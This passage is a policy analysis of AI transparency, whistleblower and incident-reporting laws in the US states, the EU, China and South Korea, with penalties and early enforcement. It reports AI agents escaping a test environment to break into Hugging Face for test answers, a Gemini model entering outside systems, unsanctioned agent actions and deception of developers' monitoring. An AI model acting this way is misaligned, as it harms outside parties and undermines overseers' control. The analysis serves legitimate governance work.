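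Trade secrecy is the other obstacle to sharing information. A detailed account of a model's dangerous ability may reveal how the company trained it, which could help competitors catch up. A company that reports its own weaknesses also has no guarantee that others will do the same.

The EU code encourages cooperation but does not require it. Its introductory text recognizes the advantages of sharing test methods and equipment, and mentions agreements to share information about risks. Under the binding part, signatories are expected to consider relevant information about similar models, including serious incidents and near misses, but the companies that have that information are not obliged to supply it.

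The AI Office could help with this. It receives reports from many developers, and signatories must take into account relevant information it sends them. The office might warn all signatories about a weakness without naming the company that found it. Confidentiality rules would limit how much detail it could share, but companies would not have to negotiate with their rivals, which should reduce the competition problem. SB 53 and the Illinois law have no similar arrangement.

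### Disclosures by employees

A company unwilling to reveal bad news can leave it out of its reports. Employees can reveal it instead, if they can do so without losing their jobs. In June 2024, a group of current and former OpenAI employees published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The California State Assembly notes that the letter criticized AI companies' "weak obligations" to share what they know about risks.

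SB 53 gives special protection to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. To be protected, they need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. The company may not retaliate against them or use a contract to silence them.

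A large developer must also provide an anonymous internal channel for disclosures, send monthly updates to the person who used it, and normally share the disclosures with its officers and directors each quarter. In court, the employee must show that the disclosure probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing anyway. This demanding standard makes the protection much more credible.

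Other employees in California have less protection. METR explains that the state's general law covers anyone who reports a violation of SB 53 or another statute. But releasing a dangerous model may not violate any statute, since SB 53 leaves that decision to the company. An engineer outside the safety team who reports a lawful but dangerous release could therefore be unprotected. The late changes to SB 53 that made the internal-use summaries confidential also removed its protection for contractors, although outside testers may be among the first to notice a problem.

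Illinois covers more people, because its general whistleblower law protects any employee who in good faith tells a government agency about a substantial and specific danger to public safety, whether or not a law is broken. The new act also protects disclosures of any violation of its own rules. This provision does not specify who may receive the information, so METR thinks it may protect disclosures to journalists. The practical effect will probably be modest unless frontier developers employ many people in Illinois.

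An early draft of New York's RAISE Act also protected employees, but lawmakers removed those provisions before the State Senate passed the bill in June 2025, and the 2026 amendment did not restore them. New York's general labor law still protects workers who report an illegal practice or a substantial danger to public safety to a supervisor or a public body, but they do not get the anonymous channel and regular updates that California requires.

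The strongest protection in the EU is the Whistleblowing Directive, which METR says covers employees whose contracts fall under EU law. They can report to the AI Office through an online tool. The code itself mentions non-retaliation only as an example of a "healthy risk culture", which gives little security to staff in San Francisco, where several of the most important developers are based.

### One failed test under each set of rules

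Suppose all three state laws are in full force, and a company tests a new model's safeguards in March. A simple trick gets the model to explain how to make a nerve agent in 30 of 100 attempts. The company improves the safeguards, reduces the figure to 2 in 100, and releases the model on 1 June.

| Who might learn of the failure | What they would learn | When |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Probably both results and the remaining weakness | By 1 June, or up to 15 business days later |
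| The American public | A summary of the results, possibly only the final one | By 1 June |
| California's emergency office | Only what the company includes in its assessment of internal use | The next quarterly summary |
| Illinois auditor | Both results, if the framework covers the test | The next annual audit |
| South Korea's science ministry | The results of the company's risk assessment | When the company submits them |
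| China's internet regulator | Probably nothing, since the filing tests do not single out weapons | Before a public launch |
| US and UK testing institutes | The failure, if they ran the test or the company told them | Possibly before release |
| Other developers | The trick, if the company chooses to share it | At any time |
| Readers of the company's OECD report | Probably only its general testing methods | The next voluntary update |

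Japan and Canada do not specifically require the company to report the result to their officials, who would probably have to rely on what the company published elsewhere.

The American public might never learn about the 30 successful attempts in March. SB 53 requires a summary of the results, and the company could argue that only the final test describes the model it released. The company could not make a materially misleading statement about the risk, but whether omitting the earlier figure would mislead anyone is debatable. The EU code calls for all relevant results, so the omission would be much harder to justify there.

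If the company abandoned the release, it would not have to produce a public report in the United States or a model report in the EU. Even if it still used the model internally, it might leave the trick out of California's quarterly summary, because a weakness that helps outside customers misuse a model is not obviously a risk from internal use.

Under SB 53, a safety tester who reasonably believed in March that the company was about to release a dangerous model could go to California's attorney general immediately. No other provision of the law would bring this test result to state officials before the release.

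### Openness, trade secrets and attackers

Companies have good reasons to keep some information from the public. If the company in this example published the trick before fixing it, anyone could use it to get instructions for a nerve agent. Even the failure rate alone might encourage attackers to look for the remaining weakness. But people try to break the safeguards of popular models anyway, and customers and other researchers need to know how well those safeguards work. A company can usually publish the failure rate and withhold the method.

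Claims about trade secrets are harder to judge. A training technique may be very valuable to a competitor, but a developer can also describe an embarrassing result as commercially sensitive. The developer benefits from a broad redaction in either case, so someone with no stake in the decision should be able to see the unredacted text.

Giving officials the originals has its own risk, because each additional copy could be stolen. The EU's model reports describe a model's architecture in general terms and the company's plans for the next six months, which would interest both rivals and foreign spies. California therefore has good reason to restrict access to its internal-use summaries, though the restrictions also prevent outsiders from checking whether the state uses the information.

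A duty to disclose also does not oblige a company to fix the problems it reveals. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that "mere transparency is insufficient", which seems right for the most serious risks.

California could make its current rules more reliable without requiring companies to publish more. SB 53 already requires companies to keep the unredacted versions of their published documents for five years. The state could require them to give a small office access to those versions at release, so it could check whether each redaction protects a real secret. The office would need technical staff and good security, but companies would have almost nothing new to write.

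## Writing the duty to report incidents

Developers write most of their reports to governments when they release a model or at the end of a quarter. Deciding when to file an incident report is harder, because the developer must first conclude that something has gone wrong and that the law covers it.

A law on incident reporting has to settle five points: which events count, who reports them, who receives the report, how quickly it must arrive, and what happens next. The Hiroshima code of 2023 left most of these open. The definition of a reportable event matters most, because even a short deadline has no effect on events that the definition excludes.

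### What counts as an incident

California, New York and Illinois use the same definition. A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident", which means any of these events:

- Someone accesses, changes or steals a model's weights without authorization, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
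- A model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Behavior in a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

The first three kinds of event all require actual harm, and an event counts as a catastrophe only if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. Deception is therefore the only kind that a developer has to report before anyone is harmed.

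The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*). The definition sets no minimum number of victims.

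Suppose a chatbot gives a user dangerously wrong medical advice and the user dies. In the EU this could be a serious incident, because indirect harm counts. None of the three states would probably require a report, since the developer never lost control of the model and one death is far below a catastrophe.

The EU definition is wider but harder to apply. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* that a developer would have to identify every relevant fundamental-rights obligation, work out what would breach it, and find signs of a breach in its own data. California's numerical limits are much clearer but leave out moderate harm. For example, a breach that caused documented psychological harm to 10,000 users would fall below both limits.

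Gomez and colleagues prefer the approach in the EU's rules for banks and other financial firms, which set several smaller thresholds. These include whether an incident affects more than 100,000 clients, lasts more than 24 hours or reaches two or more member states. A developer could check most of these on the first day.

### Who reports, to whom and how fast

| | What counts | Who reports | To whom | How fast | What follows |
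|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Critical safety incidents | Frontier developers, whatever their revenue | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery | Official review; anonymized yearly summary from January 2027 |
| New York, from January 2027 | Same as California | Same as California | Office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours from a determination or a reasonable belief | Official review; anonymized yearly summary from January 2028 |
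| Illinois, from January 2027 | Same as California | Same as California | Emergency management agency and attorney general | 72 hours from a reasonable belief | Official review; anonymized yearly summary from January 2029 |
| European Union | Serious incidents | Providers of models with systemic risk | AI Office | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | Updates every four weeks and a final report |
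| China | Illegal content; larger cybersecurity incidents | Providers of public AI services; network operators | The responsible regulators | No fixed deadline for content; usually 4 hours for larger cybersecurity incidents | Correction of the model; a summary report after a cybersecurity incident |
| South Korea | AI safety incidents that the company monitors | Companies above the compute threshold | Ministry of Science and ICT | No deadline for a single incident in the AI Basic Act | The company submits the results of its risk management |

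All three states also give developers only 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, about a critical safety incident that could soon kill or seriously injure someone.

The enacted text of the Illinois law sets an ordinary deadline of 72 hours, though some summaries give it as 15 days. In New York, Governor Hochul proposed California's 15-day deadline and would have required a report only when an incident had definitely taken place. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), legislators won both a shorter deadline and a duty to report when a company reasonably believes that an incident has occurred.

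The second change, which starts the deadline at reasonable belief, may matter more because it leaves companies much less room to delay. California's 15 days run from "discovering" the incident, as Counsel Stack's copy of the statute shows, so a company could argue that it had discovered nothing until its investigation was complete. This worry is realistic, since OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached the country's Medicare statistics portal, and then sent the email to a general public inbox. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI later apologized and admitted it should have shared preliminary findings before it finished investigating.

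The states require a report to include only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, and "a short and plain statement" of what happened, though the reporting forms in New York and Illinois must also cover whether the incident involved internal use of a model. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but doesn't have to. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) requires officials to review each report and lets them pass it to other government bodies, but doesn't require anyone to investigate.

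Members of the public can also report incidents to the states, which is useful because developers' own monitoring misses many of them. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

### The EU code's deadlines and follow-up reports

The AI Act's "without undue delay" gives no number of days, so the code of practice sets outer limits that depend on the harm. METR's comparison gives four:

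| What the model was involved in | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious damage to property, the environment, people's health or their fundamental rights | 15 days |

A company must report damage to infrastructure or a death if it reasonably suspects a causal link to its model, without waiting for proof, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. If the company doesn't yet have some of the required information, it says so in the report and sends what it has.

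It is odd that developers get five times as long to report a death as to report a disrupted power grid. The grid deadline may be shorter because a damaged grid can endanger many more people while officials wait, but a model that has caused one death could also cause another. The American emergency rule is better on this point because it depends on whether someone is still in danger.

The EU code requires much more after the first report. The company must send an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. If a company discovered on 1 March that someone had stolen a model's weights, its first report would be due by 6 March and updates by about 3 April and 1 May. If it resolved the incident on 10 May, the final report would be due by 9 July.

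These reports must explain the chain of events, the root cause, and what the company has done or recommends. They must also include any related patterns from the company's monitoring, which can include data on near misses (events that could have caused serious harm but did not). The company must keep its records for at least five years and tell the businesses and people who use its models how to report incidents.

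### China and South Korea's older reporting channels

Researchers disagree about whether China has a reporting duty for AI incidents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counted China and the EU as the only jurisdictions with one in July 2025. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) found one only in the EU and California in May 2026.

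The works probably disagree because they count different things as AI incidents. China's Interim Measures require providers of generative AI services to stop illegal content when they find it, correct the model and report to the authorities. This reporting duty mainly concerns what a chatbot writes. Separate national rules on cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, give most network operators four hours to report larger incidents. These rules apply whether or not AI was involved and concern damage to networks and data more than a developer's loss of control over a model.

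South Korea's Article 32 requires companies above its compute threshold to monitor and respond to AI safety incidents, but it doesn't set a deadline for reporting individual incidents. The country's general network law requires hacked online services to report within 24 hours, but again only because of the hacking.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* found that reporting duties mostly rely on channels set up under other areas of law, so they apply to the companies those laws already covered. For example, a bank may have to report the failure of a model it uses, while the model's developer does not. Japan, the United Kingdom and Canada have no separate duty for developers to report AI incidents.

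### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped from a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a public platform for sharing AI models, to get the answers to the test. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model, and apparently no human had told them to do it.

Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI revealed five days later that its agents were responsible. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) calls the breach the first known autonomous cyber incident by systems that were not yet public.

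California officials said that the breach did not meet the state's reporting threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026), a policy brief from GovAI, a research organization that studies AI governance. Arnold and Llerena's analysis suggests this was because the breach injured nobody and caused limited financial damage, so only the deception category, which has several conditions, could apply.

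The agents may not have deceived OpenAI. They got round its restrictions and tried to complete the test with stolen answers, but they may have used every available means without hiding anything. Arnold and Llerena think the condition about testing was arguably met. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking in a controlled environment, not to provoke an attack on a real company. The hardest condition to meet was that the incident show a materially increased catastrophic risk, because a breach that hurt nobody falls far short of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

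The officials' conclusion is reasonable, but California could defend a stricter reading. The state's definition of catastrophic risk lists a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model that evades its developer's control. The breach had both features and lacked only the scale. An official could argue that the breach made a larger disaster of the same kind look more likely, which is all this condition requires. The question of deception would remain, and New York and Illinois will have the same problem when their laws take effect.

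OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office of the incident, most likely because it had signed the code of practice, which sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. The Commission's guidelines also treat such breaches as serious incidents. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that OpenAI had to report this one. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the AI Office found the disclosure insufficient and that the Commission later questioned both OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

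### How a similar event could escape the EU rule

The AI Act's definition covers fewer incidents than the code's list of deadlines. Fischer and Presta note that the Hugging Face breach arguably falls outside the Act, because it did not cause a death or injury, disrupt critical infrastructure, infringe fundamental rights or seriously harm property. The Commission's guidelines fill this gap but are not binding. A company could therefore argue that the five-day deadline applies only to breaches that already meet the legal definition. This argument would be easiest for a company that has not signed the code, such as Meta.

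Unreleased models are another difficulty. The AI Act does not apply to "research, testing and development" of models before they go on the market, but this exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) describes uncertainty about what happens when a model leaves a supposedly closed test and affects real systems. OpenAI meant to run a laboratory test, but for Hugging Face the conditions were real.

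*You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that the act may cover models a company never releases. This seems the better reading, since an escaped model does the same damage whether or not customers can buy it. But until a court or lawmakers settle the matter, a company could argue that it doesn't have to report incidents involving unreleased models.

The uncertainty has already affected another case, a later incident known as RubyGems. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI filed no formal report on it (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, 2026). The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv notes that the law is not entirely clear about how severe an event must be to require a report.

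### Changing the facts

Small changes to the Hugging Face case show how much depends on each definition. In the first version, a thief copies the model's weights and nobody is injured. In the second, the agents enter a hospital's network and interfere with equipment that keeps patients alive, but staff have protected everyone so far. In the third, OpenAI's engineers stop the agents after they leave the test environment but before they reach anyone else's system. The table below assumes that all the state laws are in force, that the AI Act covers the model, and that the company has signed the EU code and operates in each country.

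| | Stolen weights | Patients at risk | Agents stopped in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | No report | Only if the deception category applies; then 24 hours | Only if the deception category applies; then 15 days |
| New York and Illinois | No report | Only if the deception category applies; then 24 hours | Only if the deception category applies; then 72 hours |
| European Union | 5 days | 2 days for serious, irreversible disruption; otherwise probably 5 days as a breach | No separate report |
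| China | Probably 4 hours, if the theft is large enough | Probably 4 hours, if the disruption is large enough | Probably no report |
| South Korea | 24 hours under the general network law | No deadline specific to AI; the hospital may have its own duty | Possibly part of the results sent to the ministry |

The state laws fail most clearly when a model's weights are stolen. A thief could remove the safeguards from the copied model and use it for years, and the developer could never switch that copy off. Yet the developer has to report the theft only once it results in death or bodily injury. The developer may have no way of knowing about that harm, because it happens somewhere the developer can't see.

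The 24-hour rule applies only to a "critical safety incident", so it is narrower than a general duty to warn people in danger. Loss of control becomes such an incident when it causes death or bodily injury. In the hospital case, if the agents have endangered 20 patients but injured none, the developer may have no duty under these laws to alert anyone. Once one patient is injured and the others remain in danger, it has 24 hours to do so. Lawmakers probably didn't intend this, and they could correct it by applying the 24-hour rule to any loss of control that puts a life at risk.

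When engineers stop the agents in time, almost no regulator has a right to hear about it promptly. In the EU, the company would send near-miss data with its report on a related serious incident, but in this case there was no such incident. The AI Office might still learn of the escape later, since the company must update its model report if something seriously undermines its case that the risks are acceptable. In the American states, the escape might appear in a quarterly summary on internal use if the company includes it in an assessment.

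### Near misses and the limits of waiting for harm

Near misses are the largest gap in reporting duties. No binding AI framework required companies to report them when Gomez and colleagues surveyed the field in April 2026. They find that international aviation rules, by contrast, require investigations of near misses, and that banking rules treat them as evidence about risk. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) rates countries' reporting systems partly on whether they explicitly cover near misses.

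The case for including them is especially strong in AI because the developer often sees only the start of an accident. It may know that its model explained how to make a weapon, but not whether the user built one. Officials may find the weapon without knowing about the model. If reporting depends on confirmed harm, neither side knows to contact the other. Gomez and colleagues call this "detection asymmetry" and note that developers see the danger first but have the least reason to report it.

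International health rules require a country to report any case of smallpox, even if the patient recovers. Gomez and colleagues propose a similar rule for three kinds of AI event, which would be reported even if they caused no harm: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; theft of model weights; and loss of the developer's control. Arnold and Llerena also want states' reporting rules to cover model theft and loss of control even when no harm results, along with unexpected events that reveal dangerous abilities or security failures.

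GovAI recommends that laws cover near misses and also incidents during training, testing and internal use. The state laws already cover some internal incidents, since their definition doesn't require a company to have released the model, but they set a high threshold for harm. In the EU, the larger obstacle is the exemption for research and testing, so the two sets of laws would need different amendments to cover internal incidents.

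These incidents are no longer rare. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 cases, in ten test runs, of agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems or people. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) describes a Google test in which a Gemini model got into three companies' systems, partly by guessing login details that it believed were within the test's scope. Fischer and Presta report that Google told the public nearly two months later, when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. They conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met the state laws' threshold.

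### Small events that add up

Gomez and colleagues tested their own eight-part reporting framework on ten incidents. For each one, they asked whether the framework would have triggered an international response, then changed details to see when the answer changed. Five incidents called for a response, two for an alert and three for no action. The method involves a lot of judgment, and the sample is small. The test also doesn't show how a court would apply SB 53 or the AI Act, although the researchers use the results to identify weaknesses in both laws.

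In one test case, people used xAI's Grok to make sexual images of others without their consent. At the peak, users produced about 6,700 an hour. Each image might score only moderately on a scale of harm, but the total harm was severe. California's definition of catastrophic risk refers to "a single incident", and neither California nor the EU gives AI developers a working method for combining related events. The EU's financial rules, by contrast, require firms to add together technology incidents with the same root cause. Gomez and colleagues propose that AI developers do the same, within a set period.

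Adding events together works poorly for harms with no clear beginning or end. OpenAI has disclosed that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. If a rule treated this as one reportable incident, developers would have to report it every week, but leaving it out would miss a serious problem.

Gomez and colleagues suggest a rule modeled on how banks handle fraud. Banks expect some fraud and raise an alarm when losses exceed a set limit. An AI company would similarly report an unusual rise in the rate or severity of harm. The proposal makes sense, but it first needs common definitions and a reliable baseline. Without them, a company could set its own baseline so high that no increase would count as unusual.

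### Investigating an incident independently

A developer's incident report gives only the developer's account. OpenAI published a technical report on the Hugging Face breach and allowed METR to investigate, but the state laws required neither step. GovAI credits voluntary investigations with finding concrete lessons, but says their limited scope left important questions open. Just after the breach, Arnold and Llerena listed what outsiders didn't know, including how hard the test environment was to escape, how OpenAI noticed the problem and how long it took to respond.

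The EU code requires a root-cause analysis, but the company can write it itself. GovAI wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. It also wants rules on which data developers must preserve, since investigators can't reconstruct what an agent did if its logs have been deleted. Finally, it wants more reliable ways to trace an agent to its developer. Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had attacked it, but the public did not learn for another five days that the agent was OpenAI's.

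GovAI would also make developers plan how to fix a fault once its cause is found, have someone check that they carry out the plan, and share the lessons across the industry. Arnold and Llerena add that states should pass important information to the federal government, which has more expertise in national security. The AI Act allows the EU to share confidential information with other countries under suitable agreements, so information about a weakness reported to the EU could also help American officials.

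### Too many reports

The practical objection to wider reporting is that officials may receive more reports than they can handle. If ordinary tests produced unsanctioned actions at the rate the British institute recorded, a developer that ran 500 tests a year would have about 950 events to consider. Sidhu and colleagues describe the same problem inside companies, where staff already sort through large numbers of automated alerts. A small state office could easily miss one important report among hundreds of trivial ones.

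The term "near miss" is also vague. A model that tries to leave its test environment and fails might have come close to causing harm, or the barrier might have worked as planned. Sidhu and colleagues treat the boundary between an incident and a near miss as an open problem. If the law doesn't define that boundary, cautious companies will report nearly everything and others almost nothing, which would make the number of reports useless for comparing companies.

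Reporting also takes time when engineers may still be trying to stop the damage. Arnold and Llerena suggest a simple notice during an emergency and a fuller account afterward, similar to the existing approach in the EU code. Companies could put less urgent events in periodic reports, combining similar cases and leaving out identifying details.

These are good reasons to limit immediate reports, but not to ignore near misses. A state could require prompt notice when weights are stolen or an agent reaches an outside system, and collect lesser events in the quarterly summaries that large developers already send. California would have to define these events and require companies to include them, but it wouldn't need a new reporting system. Officials should also be able to change the list of events, because one that is surprising in 2026 may be well understood two years later.

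### Reports that incriminate the company

A company that reports an incident may be giving evidence against itself. Illinois sends every report to the attorney general, who can sue the company for breaking its safety framework. New York's office must consider sending reports to the state's attorney general. Both states exempt the reports from public-records requests, but the exemption doesn't stop officials from using them. American companies have no constitutional right to withhold a report on the grounds that it would incriminate them, although individual employees have a right against self-incrimination.

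The criminal risk may be smaller than it looks. Fischer and Presta explain that the main federal hacking law requires proof of intentional unauthorized access, which is hard to show when an agent acts without instructions. A company might worry more about lawsuits, damage to its reputation and closer attention from regulators. Arnold and Llerena warn that as long as reporting is mostly voluntary, companies that share information face more scrutiny than those that stay quiet. A compulsory rule reduces this disadvantage because competitors must report too.

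A duty to report incidents could discourage companies from looking for problems. If a company must report whatever its monitoring finds, it can reduce its legal risk by monitoring less. Minimum standards for monitoring and record-keeping would help, and so would some protection for companies that come forward.

GovAI proposes trying out such protection, known as a safe harbor, to encourage early and candid reports. Investigators of near misses in aviation already work under a no-blame principle meant to prevent future accidents. But the protection might go too far if a prompt report excused AI developers for ignoring a known danger. A safer version would bar officials from using the report itself to seek a penalty, but let them punish reckless conduct they could prove from other evidence. A company that reported late or left out what it knew would lose the protection.

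## Enforcing the duties and keeping them in force

A company that hides an incident or skips a promised test may break the law in several jurisdictions at once. The consequences depend partly on the size of the fine and partly on whether officials find out. The duty also has to remain in force long enough for someone to enforce it.

### Penalties for a developer with $20 billion in turnover

The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For a developer with $20 billion in annual turnover, the maximum is $600 million, or about 11 days of turnover. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, or about 26 minutes of that developer's turnover.

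| | Highest fine for this developer | Who imposes it | What else officials can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | $600 million | European Commission | Demand documents, inspect the model, order safeguards, restrict or recall the model |
| California | $1 million per violation | A court, if the attorney general sues | Subpoena documents |
| New York, from January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, up to $3 million for later ones | A court, if the attorney general sues | Adopt more detailed rules |
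| Illinois | Civil penalties | A court, if the attorney general sues | Request the full audit report, from 2028 |
| South Korea | About $20,000 | Ministry of Science and ICT | Order the company to correct or suspend its conduct |
| China | About $1.4 million under cybersecurity law; $1 billion under data protection law | The internet regulator and other agencies | Withhold a filing number or suspend the service |

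China's 2023 measures on generative AI mostly rely on penalties in other laws. The Cybersecurity Law, as revised in 2025, allows fines of up to 10 million yuan. The Personal Information Protection Law allows fines of up to 5% of annual turnover. In 2022, the internet regulator fined the ride-hailing company Didi about 8 billion yuan under that law and two others. But these fines would not apply to a developer that only failed to test for severe risks, since China does not appear to require such tests yet.

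The €15 million alternative matters for smaller companies in the EU. For a developer with €80 million in turnover, 3% would be only €2.4 million, so the €15 million figure applies, which is almost a fifth of its turnover. The civil penalties in California's SB 53, by contrast, apply only to large frontier developers. A developer with $500 million or less in revenue must report critical safety incidents but faces no civil penalty under the act for failing to do so.

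These figures are all ceilings, and regulators rarely impose the maximum for a first breach, but they still affect what a company can expect to gain by breaking the law. Suppose the $20 billion developer would gain $10 million by skipping a test and releasing a model earlier. If money were its only concern, a $600 million fine would deter it as long as the chance of being caught was above 1.7%. A $1 million fine would not deter it even if discovery were certain, because it would still gain $9 million. California could penalize several violations separately, but it would need 600 of them to match the EU's ceiling.

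A company that loses a public lawsuit over safety may also lose customers and government contracts, which could easily cost it more than $1 million. The American fines are therefore less trivial than they look, but their deterrent effect depends on how much the public cares about safety.

### Inspecting, restricting and recalling models

The AI Act gives the Commission several powers besides fines, which Cornelißen (2026) lists by article in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. Under Article 91, it can demand documents and information. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model and require access to it. Under Article 93, it can order a company to meet its duties or reduce a risk, and can restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can also fine a company for refusing access or giving incomplete or misleading answers. The maximum fine is the same as for the original breach,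 so a company gains little by hiding evidence.

Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission begins an inspection by issuing a decision that specifies the access it wants and the deadline. That access can include the model's source code, its weights and the infrastructure it runs on, and can extend to all the access the developer gives its own employees. The Commission can require the developer to switch off logging of the inspectors' activity, so that the developer cannot learn their test questions. If the Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider any contracts they had with that developer or others over at least the previous 12 months.

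Inspectors with this much access could rerun a developer's test for biological weapons risk and compare the results. No American state official has a similar power under the new laws.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. In an urgent case, it can act before opening proceedings, and can keep a model off the market if it finds signs of a breach and a risk of serious damage. Such action could be almost as fast as the US export-control directive against Anthropic in June 2026, but the Commission, unlike the US government, has to identify a duty under the AI Act that the company appears to have broken.

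An order under Article 93 usually follows a structured dialogue in which the company can offer commitments, and the Commission can make these binding. If a developer offered to keep its test agents off the internet, for example, the Commission could make that promise an enforceable duty for that developer alone. If the developer broke the commitment, the Commission could reopen the case.

State attorneys general have fewer options. They can sue, and they can subpoena documents under their general investigative powers, but SB 53 doesn't let California stop a release. Regulators in South Korea and China can suspend a company's conduct or its service.

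### The AI Office's first four months of enforcement

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. Just before then, the AI Office had 145 staff, including 34 in its regulation and compliance team and 38 in its AI safety team, according to Tech Policy Press. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, told a member of the European Parliament that most of the safety team have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity (Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*).

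The Commission expects to add about 40 posts to the two teams in 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. That would bring them to roughly 110 people. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the nonprofit Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Tech Policy Press that only about 35 people work on enforcement, and that they should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models.

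The office began more broadly than that, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). The two teams therefore have little more than two people per company. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model developers, infers from the questions that the office expects companies to have their documentation ready and to have checked whether their models have systemic risk. Developers of models with systemic risk also had to answer questions about Article 55.

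OpenAI and Anthropic had already briefed the Commission about their agents' intrusions into other organizations' systems and voluntarily handed over documents. The AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), which Constantin summarizes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). Virkkunen said in October that the requests to leading developers covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring. One question was whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of.

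In November the Commission asked both companies for more information. Uuk reports that the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

So far the Commission has asked questions and appears to have fined nobody under these rules. On 11 September, however, its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not previously publicly mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents.

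Four months is too short to call the office timid, since companies need time to answer and officials need time to read the answers. But Touzet expects the first three to six months to "set the tone for years". Fining American companies also carries political risk. In July the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, and President Trump responded by accusing the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatening retaliation. The Commission announced the fine knowing that such a reaction was likely, which is some reason to take its warnings to AI developers seriously.

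### Complaints and a lawsuit in California

Less than six weeks after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking it. OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards for models with a high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The group alleged that OpenAI had rated GPT-5.3-Codex a high cybersecurity risk and released it without those safeguards. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework and that a high cybersecurity rating alone did not trigger the safeguards. It also conceded that the wording was "ambiguous".

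That reply shows how a company can benefit from writing its own rules badly. To win, the attorney general would have to persuade a court that OpenAI's document does not mean what OpenAI says it intended.

The Midas Project's second allegation, made in September, is simpler. OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and the watchdog said OpenAI had not published them for its latest models (Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). Anyone can check whether a document is on a website, so there is less room to argue about what the framework meant.

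California has taken formal action over the Hugging Face incident instead. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). In mid-November he sued the company, alleging chiefly that it misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Department of Justice, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). Bonta also calls OpenAI a public nuisance (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit*, 2026).

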